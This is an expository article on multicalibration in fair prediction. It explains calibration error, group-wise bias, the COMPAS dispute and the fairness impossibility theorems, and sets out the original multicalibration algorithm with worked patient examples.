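# Multicalibration: groups, prediction buckets and the L_p error metric

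## Calibration, groups and prediction buckets

Multicalibration is a condition on predictors, which are rules that predict probabilities. A predictor takes the available facts about an individual, such as a patient's age and test results, and returns a predicted probability v, between 0 and 1, that some outcome occurs. The variable Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. Multicalibration requires the predictions to match the actual frequency of the outcome at every level of prediction, both across the whole population and inside each group in a chosen family of groups.

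*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as protection against one kind of algorithmic discrimination. It describes a hypothetical lender whose learning algorithm is optimized mainly for the customers expected to be most profitable, and assigns everyone in a poorer community the same low chance of repaying, including those who would repay. Multicalibration extends calibration, a much older condition from the forecasting literature.

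### Calibration

Among people who receive a prediction of 0.6, 60% should turn out to have the outcome. If that holds, and the corresponding statement holds for every other value the predictor uses, the predictor is calibrated. In symbols:

E[Y | prediction = v] = v, for every value v that the predictor uses

Here E[Y | …] means the average of Y among the individuals who satisfy the condition after the bar. The same definition applies when Y is any quantity between 0 and 1, and v is then a prediction of its mean.

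In this example, the entire population is 1,000 patients, so there is no sampling error. A predictor gives 500 of them a 0.6 chance of hospital admission within the year and the other 500 a 0.2 chance. The hospital then admits 300 of the first 500 and 100 of the second. These rates, 60% and 20%, match the predictions, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

It would be better to know that each patient's predicted probability is right, but nobody can check that, because we observe only whether the patient enters hospital and not the underlying probability. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the field, describe two ways around this difficulty. One is to score predictions with a loss such as squared error, (v − Y)², and look for the predictor with the lowest average score. But squared error combines the predictor's mistakes with the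 randomness of the outcome, and a high score does not show which of the two caused it. The other is to measure calibration error, which can be zero even when the outcome is close to a coin toss.

Calibration also lets people act on a forecast as if it were the true probability, which Gopalan and Hu illustrate with an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, because no other way of acting on the forecast alone does better on average.

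But calibration is a weak condition. The hospital admits 400 of the 1,000 patients, so a predictor that gives every patient 0.4 is also calibrated, though it can't tell one patient from another. Two calibrated forecasters can even give different probabilities for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because each is right on average over a different set of days. In the unfinished textbook *Uncertain*, Roth treats calibration as a sanity check. A predictor that fails it cannot be giving the true probabilities, but one that passes may still be far from them.

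### Buckets and the expected calibration error

A bucket is the set of individuals who receive the same prediction v, or a prediction in the same small interval. The bucket mass, π_v, is the share of the whole population in that bucket. The patients above fall into two buckets, each with mass 0.5.

To measure how far a predictor is from calibration, take the gap between prediction and average outcome in each bucket, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with the bucket masses as weights. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

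ECE = Σ_v π_v · |v − E[Y | prediction = v]|

For the 1,000 patients, the ECE is 0. If the hospital had admitted only 250 of the patients predicted at 0.6, the gap in that bucket would have been 0.10 and the ECE would have been 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) credits the ECE to 1997 work by Foster and Vohra, and it remains the best-known measure of miscalibration. Roth's reason for the weights is that without them, one would have to measure outcome rates accurately in buckets that hold almost nobody.

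The formula works well here because the predictor uses only two values. Most predictors return long decimals, and hardly any two patients get the same one. Suppose someone shifts each of the 1,000 predictions by a different tiny amount, in the sixth decimal place. Each patient is now alone in a bucket, where the "average outcome" is either 0 or 1. A patient with a prediction near 0.6 has a gap of about 0.4 if admitted and 0.6 if not. For a prediction near 0.2, the gaps are about 0.8 and 0.2. The average gap over all patients is about 0.40, so the tiny shifts raise the computed ECE from 0 to 0.40. This increase comes entirely from the ordinary uncertainty of individual outcomes.

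Collecting data on more patients does not solve this problem. If predictions can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, most new patients will have new predicted values, and the average outcome at exactly 0.613274 stays unknown. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, conclude that in many practical cases the ECE cannot be estimated from data. The usual remedy is to pool nearby predictions until each bucket holds enough people to give a meaningful outcome rate. Roth rounds every prediction to the nearest point on the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, which moves each one by at most 1/(2m). *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) instead divides the range of predictions into intervals of equal length. Pooling requires somebody to choose the number of buckets, and *V-ECE* (2026) counts that choice among the faults of the binned estimate, along with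 a tendency to overstate the error.

### Groups

A group is a subset of the population, written as a function g(x) that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Groups may overlap, so one patient can belong to "over 65", "diabetic" and "over 65 and diabetic". They don't have to follow legally protected attributes such as race or sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues considered any set that a simple computation can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. Some later papers, including *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), let g take values between 0 and 1, so an individual can partly belong to a group.

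Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group, such as people with a particular medical history, and that 100 of them are in each bucket. In the 0.6 bucket, the hospital admits 40% of group members and 65% of the others. In the 0.2 bucket, it admits 30% of group members and 17.5% of the others.

| Prediction v | Who | Patients | Admissions | Admission rate | Conditional bias | Bucket bias |
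|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Everyone | 500 | 300 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Members | 100 | 40 | 40% | +0.20 | +0.020 |
| 0.6 | Others | 400 | 260 | 65% | −0.05 | −0.020 |
| 0.2 | Everyone | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Members | 100 | 30 | 30% | −0.10 | −0.010 |
| 0.2 | Others | 400 | 70 | 17.5% | +0.025 | +0.010 |

The totals are the same as before, so the predictor is still perfectly calibrated over the whole population. For members, however, it overpredicts by 0.20 in the 0.6 bucket and underpredicts by 0.10 in the other. Noarov and Roth (2023) explain in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that a predictor can be systematically wrong about a subset and remain calibrated if it errs in the opposite direction on everybody else. The opposite error is easy to overlook when the subset is small. The 0.6 bucket has four times as many non-members as members, so underpredicting non-members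 by 0.05 offsets overpredicting members by 0.20.

The last two columns of the table hold two different measures of the same error. Conditional bias is the average of v − Y among the members of a group in one bucket, regardless of how many there are. For members in the 0.6 bucket it is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. Bucket bias, B(v,g), averages over the whole population instead:

B(v,g) = E[ g(X) · 1{prediction = v} · (v − Y) ]

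X stands for the facts about a randomly drawn individual, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. Anyone outside the group or outside the bucket adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the average. The bucket bias is therefore the conditional bias multiplied by the share of the population in that group and that bucket. For members this gives 0.1 × 0.20 = +0.020 in the upper bucket and 0.1 × (−0.10) = −0.010 in the lower. A positive sign means overprediction. (Conventions differ here. *Multicalibration Boosting* subtracts the prediction from the outcome, which reverses every sign.)

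Conditional bias is the natural measure for a patient who wants to know how wrong the prediction is for people like her, but it is hard to estimate precisely from data. If the 100 members in the upper bucket were a random sample from a larger population, their admission rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 10 members, the standard error would be about 15 points. Bucket bias shrinks with the number of people involved, so a very inaccurate estimate from a few patients cannot dominate the total. For the same reason, a serious error in a very small group can easily look negligible.

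The ECE of a group is the sum of its bucket biases with the signs removed:

ECE of g = Σ_v |B(v,g)|

If g is 1 for everyone, this equals the ECE of the whole population. For the group's members, it is 0.020 + 0.010 = 0.030. This is an average over all 1,000 patients, so dividing it by the group's share of the population, 0.2, gives an average calibration error of 0.15 per member.

The signs must be removed before the two errors are added, or the errors would partly cancel. Members receive an average prediction of 0.40 and the hospital admits 35% of them, so a check on the group average alone would find an overprediction of 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from every member's prediction would make the group average exactly right, but the ECE would still be 0.030. Members at 0.6 would move to 0.55, still 0.15 too high, and members at 0.2 would move to 0.15, now 0.15 too low. The predictor already understated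 the risk of patients in the lower bucket, and this change would understate it further.

The umbrella argument fails for the people affected by errors of this kind. Suppose the hospital holds a bed for anyone whose chance of admission is at least 50% and phones anyone whose chance is at least 25%. If it relies on the predictor, it holds beds for 100 members whose admission rate is 40% and never phones another 100 whose rate is 30%. The predictions were safe to take at face value when averaged over all patients, but not for members.

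### The exact condition

A predictor is multicalibrated with respect to a family of groups if it is calibrated inside every group in the family:

E[Y | prediction = v, g = 1] = v, for every v and every g in the family

Noarov and Roth state the condition in this form. It requires every bucket bias B(v,g) to be zero wherever a group has members in a bucket. Ordinary calibration is the special case in which the only group is the whole population. *MCGrad* (2025) distinguishes multicalibration by its focus on the intersection of a group with an interval of predictions. The patient example shows why both are needed, since checking the buckets alone finds no error and checking the group alone finds an error of 0.05.

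A predictor that gave members 0.40 and 0.30, and the others 0.65 and 0.175, would satisfy the equation for a family of three groups: members, others and everyone. A constant prediction of 0.4 would fail because the hospital admits 35% of members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that the true probabilities satisfy the equation for any family, so the condition never rules out a correct predictor.

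How strict the equation is depends on which groups the family contains. Suppose that the 100 members in the 0.6 bucket are 50 women with an admission rate of 60% and 50 men with a rate of 20%. Changing all 100 predictions to 0.40 corrects the average for members as a group but underpredicts the women's rate by 0.20. This error goes undetected unless the family includes female members as a separate group. Adding groups corrects more errors of this kind. But if the family contained every possible subset, only the true probabilities would satisfy the equation, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a small sample is not enough to learn them. They use groups that a simple computation can identify, as a compromise between a family with few groups and one with every subset.

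Gopalan and Hu offer another way to read the equation. Suppose one list pairs each patient's prediction with the actual outcome, and a second replaces the outcome with the flip of a biased coin that lands on "admission" with the predicted probability. The two lists are statistically identical if the predictor is calibrated. Otherwise, the ECE is exactly the total variation distance between them, meaning the largest difference in probability that any event can have under the two distributions. For the 1,000 patients the distance is zero. With a third column for group membership, the lists differ, because the real one has 40 admissions among members at 0.6 and the simulated one has about 60. Multicalibration requires the lists to remain statistically identical whichever group from the family fills the third column, an equivalence that Gopalan and Hu credit to work by Dwork and colleagues in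 2021.

A predictor learned from a finite sample cannot be expected to satisfy the equation exactly, so working definitions allow some deviation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues originally set a fixed tolerance within each group. Other definitions limit a total, such as the weighted L_p error in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), which raises each bucket's bias to a power p before adding.

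## Calibration within groups as a test of fairness, 2016–2018

Educational and psychological testing already had a standard of fairness that required the same score to correspond to the same outcome rate in every group. In 2016 this standard became part of a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that Broward County, Florida, used mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Reporters at the news organization ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Their critics replied that it met the standard because it was calibrated by race.

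### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates each defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and checked whether the police arrested each person again within two years. They counted any medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

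| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share rearrested | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: share of those not rearrested who had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share of those rearrested who had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value: share of those with a medium or high score who were rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

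ProPublica based its accusation on the two error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

Northpointe's reply relied on the positive predictive value, which was similar for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equality on this measure predictive parity. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argued for calibration instead. They objected to merging the medium and high categories because Northpointe had designed the score to give three levels of risk, not a yes or no. Using ProPublica's data, they found that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores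 were rearrested. The rates were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high ones. They found no significant effect of race in a regression that controlled for the score.

Rearrest rates differed more by race for Northpointe's separate violent crime score. In its high category, 38% of white defendants and 47% of Black defendants were rearrested for a violent offense. Flores and colleagues again found no significant effect of race after accounting for the 10-point score, but that is weaker evidence of calibration than equal rates would be.

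In this dispute, calibration meant that a given COMPAS score, such as 7, went with the same rearrest rate for both races. This is slightly weaker than requiring predicted rates to match actual ones, a test that could not be applied because COMPAS scores are not probabilities. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the two-year datasets that ProPublica had built and many researchers had reused.

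### The impossibility results

ProPublica's figures and its critics' figures could both be correct. Chouldechova showed that if two groups have different base rates, a score with the same positive predictive value in both cannot also have the same false positive rate and false negative rate, unless it produces no false positives or flags nobody.

The proof needs only counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and say that the score "flags" anyone above the cutoff. Of the pN people who reoffend, the score flags a share 1 − FNR, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because PPV is the share of flags that are correct. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

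FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that two groups have 100 people each, and that in both groups the score flags 60% of reoffenders and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group, 50 people reoffend. The score flags 30 of them and 20 others, so the false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In the second group, 40 people reoffend. The score flags 24 of them and 16 others, so the false positive rate is 16 out of 60, or about 27%. To raise that rate to 40% without changing the predictive value, the score would have to flag 36 reoffenders and 24 others. It would then miss 10% of reoffenders in the second group, compared with 40% in the first.

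The identity also implies that if Black defendants in the COMPAS data had the same base rate as white defendants, with their predictive value and false negative rate unchanged, their false positive rate would be about 27% instead of 45%.

The difference in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone whose risk score is above the cutoff. If the policy added 12 months, then under ProPublica's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

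Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- The score is a probability and is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

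All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate:

(1 − p)x + p·y = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone receives a score of 0 or 1 and every score is right. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The results apply to human judgments as well as to algorithms.

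The two theorems do not rule out a calibrated score with equal error rates. A calibrated score can have different predictive values above a given cutoff, because the people above it may be spread differently over the higher scores in each group. Chouldechova's identity then allows equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when this is possible and removed the error-rate differences from COMPAS while keeping it calibrated. The average scores that Kleinberg and colleagues compare must still differ.

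Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues against equalizing error rates, though it does not conclude that calibration is enough. Its objection is that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, including among people far from the cutoff. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalize the false positive rates for violent crime by blurring the differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, but the rates became equal only once the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guessing.

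### Hidden subgroups and coarse scores

COMPAS was nearly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point gap held across the scale. ProPublica had noticed the same problem. Among defendants with high scores, 47.5% of women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. Women made up only 1,175 of the 6,172 defendants in one of ProPublica's samples, so their lower rates had little effect on the totals.

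Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin does use separate tools, and its Supreme Court has upheld the practice. Other groups had received little attention in the dispute, and *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to test the score on Hispanic defendants.

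A score can also be calibrated even if it ignores useful information. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods. Suppose a neighborhood has 100 loan applicants, half with a 5% chance of default and half with a 35% chance. A bank that looks only at the neighborhood predicts 20% for everyone, and about 20 of the 100 would default, so the prediction is calibrated. If the bank lends only to applicants below 15%, it refuses all 100, including the 50 who would have qualified on their own records. When Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood default equally often, the score is also calibrated by race. A bank could use it to refuse most Black applicants if they live mainly in such neighborhoods.

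Conversely, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a score that ignores differences among white defendants, so that the riskiest of them get a score near the average and are released. Someone who sees only the scores and outcomes can't tell such a score from one made in good faith, although the paper found no evidence that any organization had done this deliberately. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) gives an extreme case, in which a score is calibrated in both groups but predicts every outcome correctly in one and provides no information about individuals in the other.

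*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* shows that ordinary training, which only minimizes average prediction error, tends to produce calibration by group without any fairness measures. A developer's report that a model is calibrated by race may therefore show little more than that the model fits the data.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Calibration compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which may differ from the outcomes that matter. COMPAS was tested against arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offense, a score calibrated to arrests overstates the risk that Black defendants pose relative to white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this bias in the recorded outcomes perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They think it is less severe for violent offenses, where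 the racial makeup of the people arrested is close to that of the offenders victims describe.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest measurement of the problem. It examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

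Unusually, the researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records. They could test whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same costs, and whether they were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. But the algorithm had been trained to predict costs, and according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, it did so equally well for both races. It therefore passed a calibration test for costs, the outcome its developers had chosen, but failed one for health, the outcome the program was meant to serve.

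The difference arises because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports a gap of $1,801 a year. That figure must compare patients at equal health, because Black patients in the sample cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients. They also had more chronic illnesses, an average of 1.90 against 1.20.

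To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, according to the health policy foundation NIHCM. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan, one of the researchers, worked when the study appeared. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while the trade publication HealthExec gives 84%. Most of the improvement came from choosing a different outcome to predict.

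### The philosophical defense

These objections show that a calibrated score may be unfair, which many defenders of calibration accept, but not that a fair score may be miscalibrated. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that calibration is not sufficient for a fair procedure but is necessary, because a miscalibrated score amounts to a different standard for each group. For example, if a judge detains everyone with a COMPAS score of 7 or more, that cutoff corresponds to a lower risk for women than for men.

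The philosopher Brian Hedden made a more ambitious argument in 2021. He imagines people assigned at random to two rooms. Each person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reports the marked chance as the probability of heads, and predicts heads if it is above one half. Hedden considers this algorithm plainly fair, because no algorithm could do better and it does not use the room to make its predictions.

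Suppose the first room has 10 coins marked 0.8 and 10 marked 0.2, and the second has 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4. If the results match the chances exactly, half the coins in each room land heads. The false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in the first room and 40% in the second. The predictive values also differ, at 80% and 60%, as do the average scores of the coins that land heads, at 0.68 and 0.52. Only calibration holds in both rooms. Hedden concludes that none of the other criteria can be necessary for fairness. Because the base rates are equal, the impossibility results cannot explain why the other criteria fail here.

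The argument is convincing against the claim that unequal error rates always prove unfairness. It supports calibration less strongly, because it shows only that this one case doesn't rule calibration out. Unlike the coins, defendants also have no mark showing their true chance of reoffending. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a published reply, written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, that builds on this difference. A coin's mark describes only that coin, whereas a recidivism score judges a person from data about other people. They consider these morally different kinds of prediction, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people.

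Others doubt that fairness requires calibration. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) considers a judge whose parole decisions rely on scores that are miscalibrated between men and women, and argues that this is not wrongful discrimination under certain assumptions about each group's welfare. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people don't usually regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and sees no good reason to treat algorithms differently.

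### Which objections finer groups could answer

Testing calibration in more groups would have exposed the error in COMPAS scores for women, and combinations such as Black women could be tested in the same way. Multicalibration was designed to address such errors across overlapping groups. Correcting them may require the score to use sex or race, which some accounts of fairness forbid.

A finer family of groups could also detect many coarse scores. The redlining bank predicts a 20% default rate for applicants whose real rate is 5%, and checking calibration on a group such as "applicants with good credit histories" would reveal the error. This works only if the bank has recorded credit histories and the family includes groups based on them.

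Differences in error rates would remain even if calibration were required in many groups. That requirement includes calibration in the original two groups, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies. The same conflict arises for every additional pair of groups with different base rates.

Using finer groups would not correct a biased outcome either. The health algorithm already predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, and adding groups by age, diagnosis or neighborhood would only make it match existing differences in spending more closely. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a separate record of the patients' health to find the problem.

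## The first definition of multicalibration and its algorithm, 2017–2018

The health algorithm went wrong because its developers had trained it to predict costs, which were a poor substitute for health. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set such problems aside and asked what can go wrong when the recorded data are accurate but the learning algorithm neglects some of the people in them, as their hypothetical lender does. Their paper defines how accurate a predictor must be for each group and gives an algorithm that achieves this accuracy.

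### The definition

The definition compares predictions with p*, the true probability of the outcome given all the information available to the algorithm. Nobody observes p*, but in a large group the average outcome is close to the average of p*. Whoever applies the definition must first choose a family of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α, such as 0.05. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if every group in the family passes this test:

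- Set aside at most a fraction α of the group's members.
- Among the remaining members who receive any given prediction v, the average of p* must be within α of v.

At α = 0.05, 10 people in a group of 200 can be left out. For the other 190, the conditional bias must be between −0.05 and +0.05 at every prediction. The members in the patient example fail this test because their biases are +0.20 and −0.10, each affecting 100 people.

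The algorithm uses a more technical version of the test, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into buckets of width λ. The members of one group in one bucket form a cell. The conditional bias must be at most α, in either direction, in every cell that holds at least a fraction αλ of the group. Smaller cells are exempt. There are 1/λ buckets, so the exempt cells together hold at most (1/λ) × αλ = α of the group, the same fraction that the original definition exempts. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction in its bucket then gives a predictor that is (α + λ)-multicalibrated in the original sense.

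The theorems assume that every group in the family makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, a requirement that is not part of the definition.

### The reasons for the allowances

The tolerance α, which is necessary with any finite sample, applies to the conditional bias. A limit on the bucket bias would be easier to evade. If that limit were 0.01, a predictor could spread the 200 members over 100 different predictions, with two people at each. Each pair is 0.2% of the population, so its bucket bias could never exceed 0.002, and every bucket would pass however wrong the predictions were.

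A limit on conditional bias creates the opposite difficulty, because a cell may contain only two people, too few to estimate an outcome rate. Exempting a fraction α of the group solves this without reopening the loophole, because the exempt cells contain few people in total.

The minimum mass γ also excludes groups too small for reliable estimation. In a random sample of 10,000 people, a group that makes up 20% of the population has about 2,000 members, enough to estimate an outcome rate in each of ten buckets. A group that makes up 0.1% has about 10 members, an average of one per bucket.

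The grid keeps the number of buckets fixed while the algorithm runs. Roth explains that without it, each correction could create a new predicted value, so the population would split into more and smaller buckets and each correction would achieve less. The procedure would still finish, but it might take a great many corrections. A finer grid allows more precise predictions but requires more time and data, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues usually take λ to be about as large as α.

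The restriction to groups that a simple function can identify has a different justification. Suppose an auditor learns the outcomes and finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the algorithm responsible only for sets that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, make the same point about classifiers, which return a yes or no instead of a probability. Without some restriction, one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified.

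### The correction algorithm

The algorithm can start from a prediction of 1/2 for everybody or from an existing predictor. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Take a group from the family and a bucket, and find the cell where they meet. Skip the cell if it holds less than a fraction αλ of the group.
2. Compare the average prediction in the cell with the average outcome there.
3. If they differ by more than α, add the difference to every prediction in the cell, so that the average becomes right. Move any prediction that falls below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest limit.
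4. Continue through all groups and buckets, and start again, until a full pass finds nothing to correct.
5. Replace each prediction with the average prediction in its bucket.

For the patient example, we use α = 0.02, buckets of width 0.1 and a family of two groups, members and everyone, and assume that the outcome rates are known exactly. The predictor starts with predictions of 0.6 and 0.2 and a squared error of 0.20.

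| Cell | Patients | Correction | Mass × (conditional bias)² | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members at 0.6 | 100 | 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.00400 | 0.19600 |
| Members at 0.2 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.10² = 0.00100 | 0.19500 |
| Everyone still at 0.6 | 400 | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.00100 | 0.19400 |
| Everyone still at 0.2 | 400 | 0.20 to 0.175 | 0.4 × 0.025² = 0.00025 | 0.19375 |

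The last two rows show why the algorithm has to recheck groups. The predictor was perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole at the start, but only because errors for members offset errors for the others. Once the members' predictions have moved to 0.40 and 0.30, the 400 patients left at 0.6 have an admission rate of 65%, so the population fails the test. A looser tolerance of 0.05 would have let the algorithm stop after two corrections.

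### Why the algorithm stops

One correction can undo another in this way, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof tracks the squared error, the average of (v − Y)² over the population.

Consider a cell that holds a share m of the population, where everyone has the prediction v and the average outcome is μ. The average squared error inside the cell is

(v − μ)² + variance of Y in the cell

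Changing the prediction from v to μ removes the term (v − μ)² and leaves the variance as it was. Nobody outside the cell is affected, so the squared error of the whole population falls by

m × (v − μ)² = (mass of the group in the bucket) × (conditional bias)²

The squared error also falls by m × (2Δ² − Δ²) = mΔ² if predictions in the cell differ slightly and the algorithm shifts them all by the same amount Δ. If a shift takes a prediction below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearer limit can only reduce the error further, because every outcome lies between 0 and 1.

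Every correction therefore achieves a minimum amount. The algorithm corrects a cell only if its bias exceeds α and it holds at least αλ of a group that itself makes up at least γ of the population. Each correction must lower the squared error by more than

α² × αλγ = α³λγ

Squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(α³λγ) corrections. This bound does not depend on the number of groups, although a larger family of groups takes longer to search.

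The bound is very loose. In the patient example, where α = 0.02, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, each correction must lower the squared error by at least 0.00000016. The error starts at 0.20, so the bound allows up to 1.25 million corrections, but the example needed four.

The bound also limits the size of the finished predictor, which consists of the starting predictor and a list of instructions. Each instruction specifies a group, a bucket and an amount to add. To make a prediction for a new patient, one runs through the list in order. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that when λ equals α, the finished predictor is at most roughly 1/(α⁴γ) times as large as a rule for recognizing a single group.

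When the algorithm works from a sample instead of known outcome rates, each cell depends on earlier corrections made from the same data. After many rounds, the algorithm may be fitting accidents of the sample. Drawing new data for every correction would avoid this but waste a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead have the algorithm submit its current average for a cell to a checking procedure. If the average is close enough, the procedure only confirms this, and otherwise it returns an estimate of the right value. The procedure uses random noise, a technique from research on data privacy, to limit how much its replies reveal about individuals in the sample. Each correction made from these estimates still lowers the squared error by at least α²/16 times the cell's mass, so the algorithm still stops. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups,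 though later work has greatly improved its dependence on α.

### The cost of searching for a group

Finding a group to correct is slow because the basic algorithm checks every group on each pass. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each patient, combinations of four facts define about 63 million groups, such as "diabetic, over 65, lives alone, not a smoker". Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. Kearns and colleagues note that d protected attributes may define 2^d groups, but that a dataset whose size grows in proportion to d is enough to estimate a rate for all of them.

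A faster method would have to find a badly predicted group without trying each in turn. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. In that problem, each individual has a label between −1 and 1, and some simple function in a given class is known to correlate with the labels. The task is to find any function, even one outside the class, that also correlates with them, though perhaps less strongly. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not come from a function in the class.

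The search becomes this problem if we label each person in one bucket with half the difference between the prediction and the outcome, (v − Y)/2, and everyone outside the bucket with 0. In the patients' upper bucket, those the hospital admits get −0.2 and the rest get +0.3. The labels in this bucket average +0.1 for members and −0.025 for others. A function equal to +1 for members and −1 for everyone else has a correlation of 0.020 with the labels, which is the members' bucket bias. An efficient learner given the labels would return this function or another that correlates with them. Predictions in the bucket tend to be too high where the returned function is positive and too low where it is negative. Subtracting a small multiple of that function from the predictions therefore lowers the squared error, even if the function matches no group in the family.

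Conversely, an efficient multicalibration algorithm can be used to solve a learning problem by training a multicalibrated predictor on the labels and keeping only the sign of each prediction. If some large group correlates with the labels, the predictor must reflect the group's average, so the signs correlate with the labels too. Multicalibration is therefore about as hard as weak agnostic learning, which computer scientists consider very difficult in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time of any multicalibration algorithm must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of groups.

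This result rules out a method that is fast for every dataset, but not one that works on most of them. Kearns and colleagues point out that logistic regression, boosting and neural networks regularly succeed on learning problems that are intractable in theory. If one of these methods can find the pattern in a dataset, it can also find the unfairly treated group.

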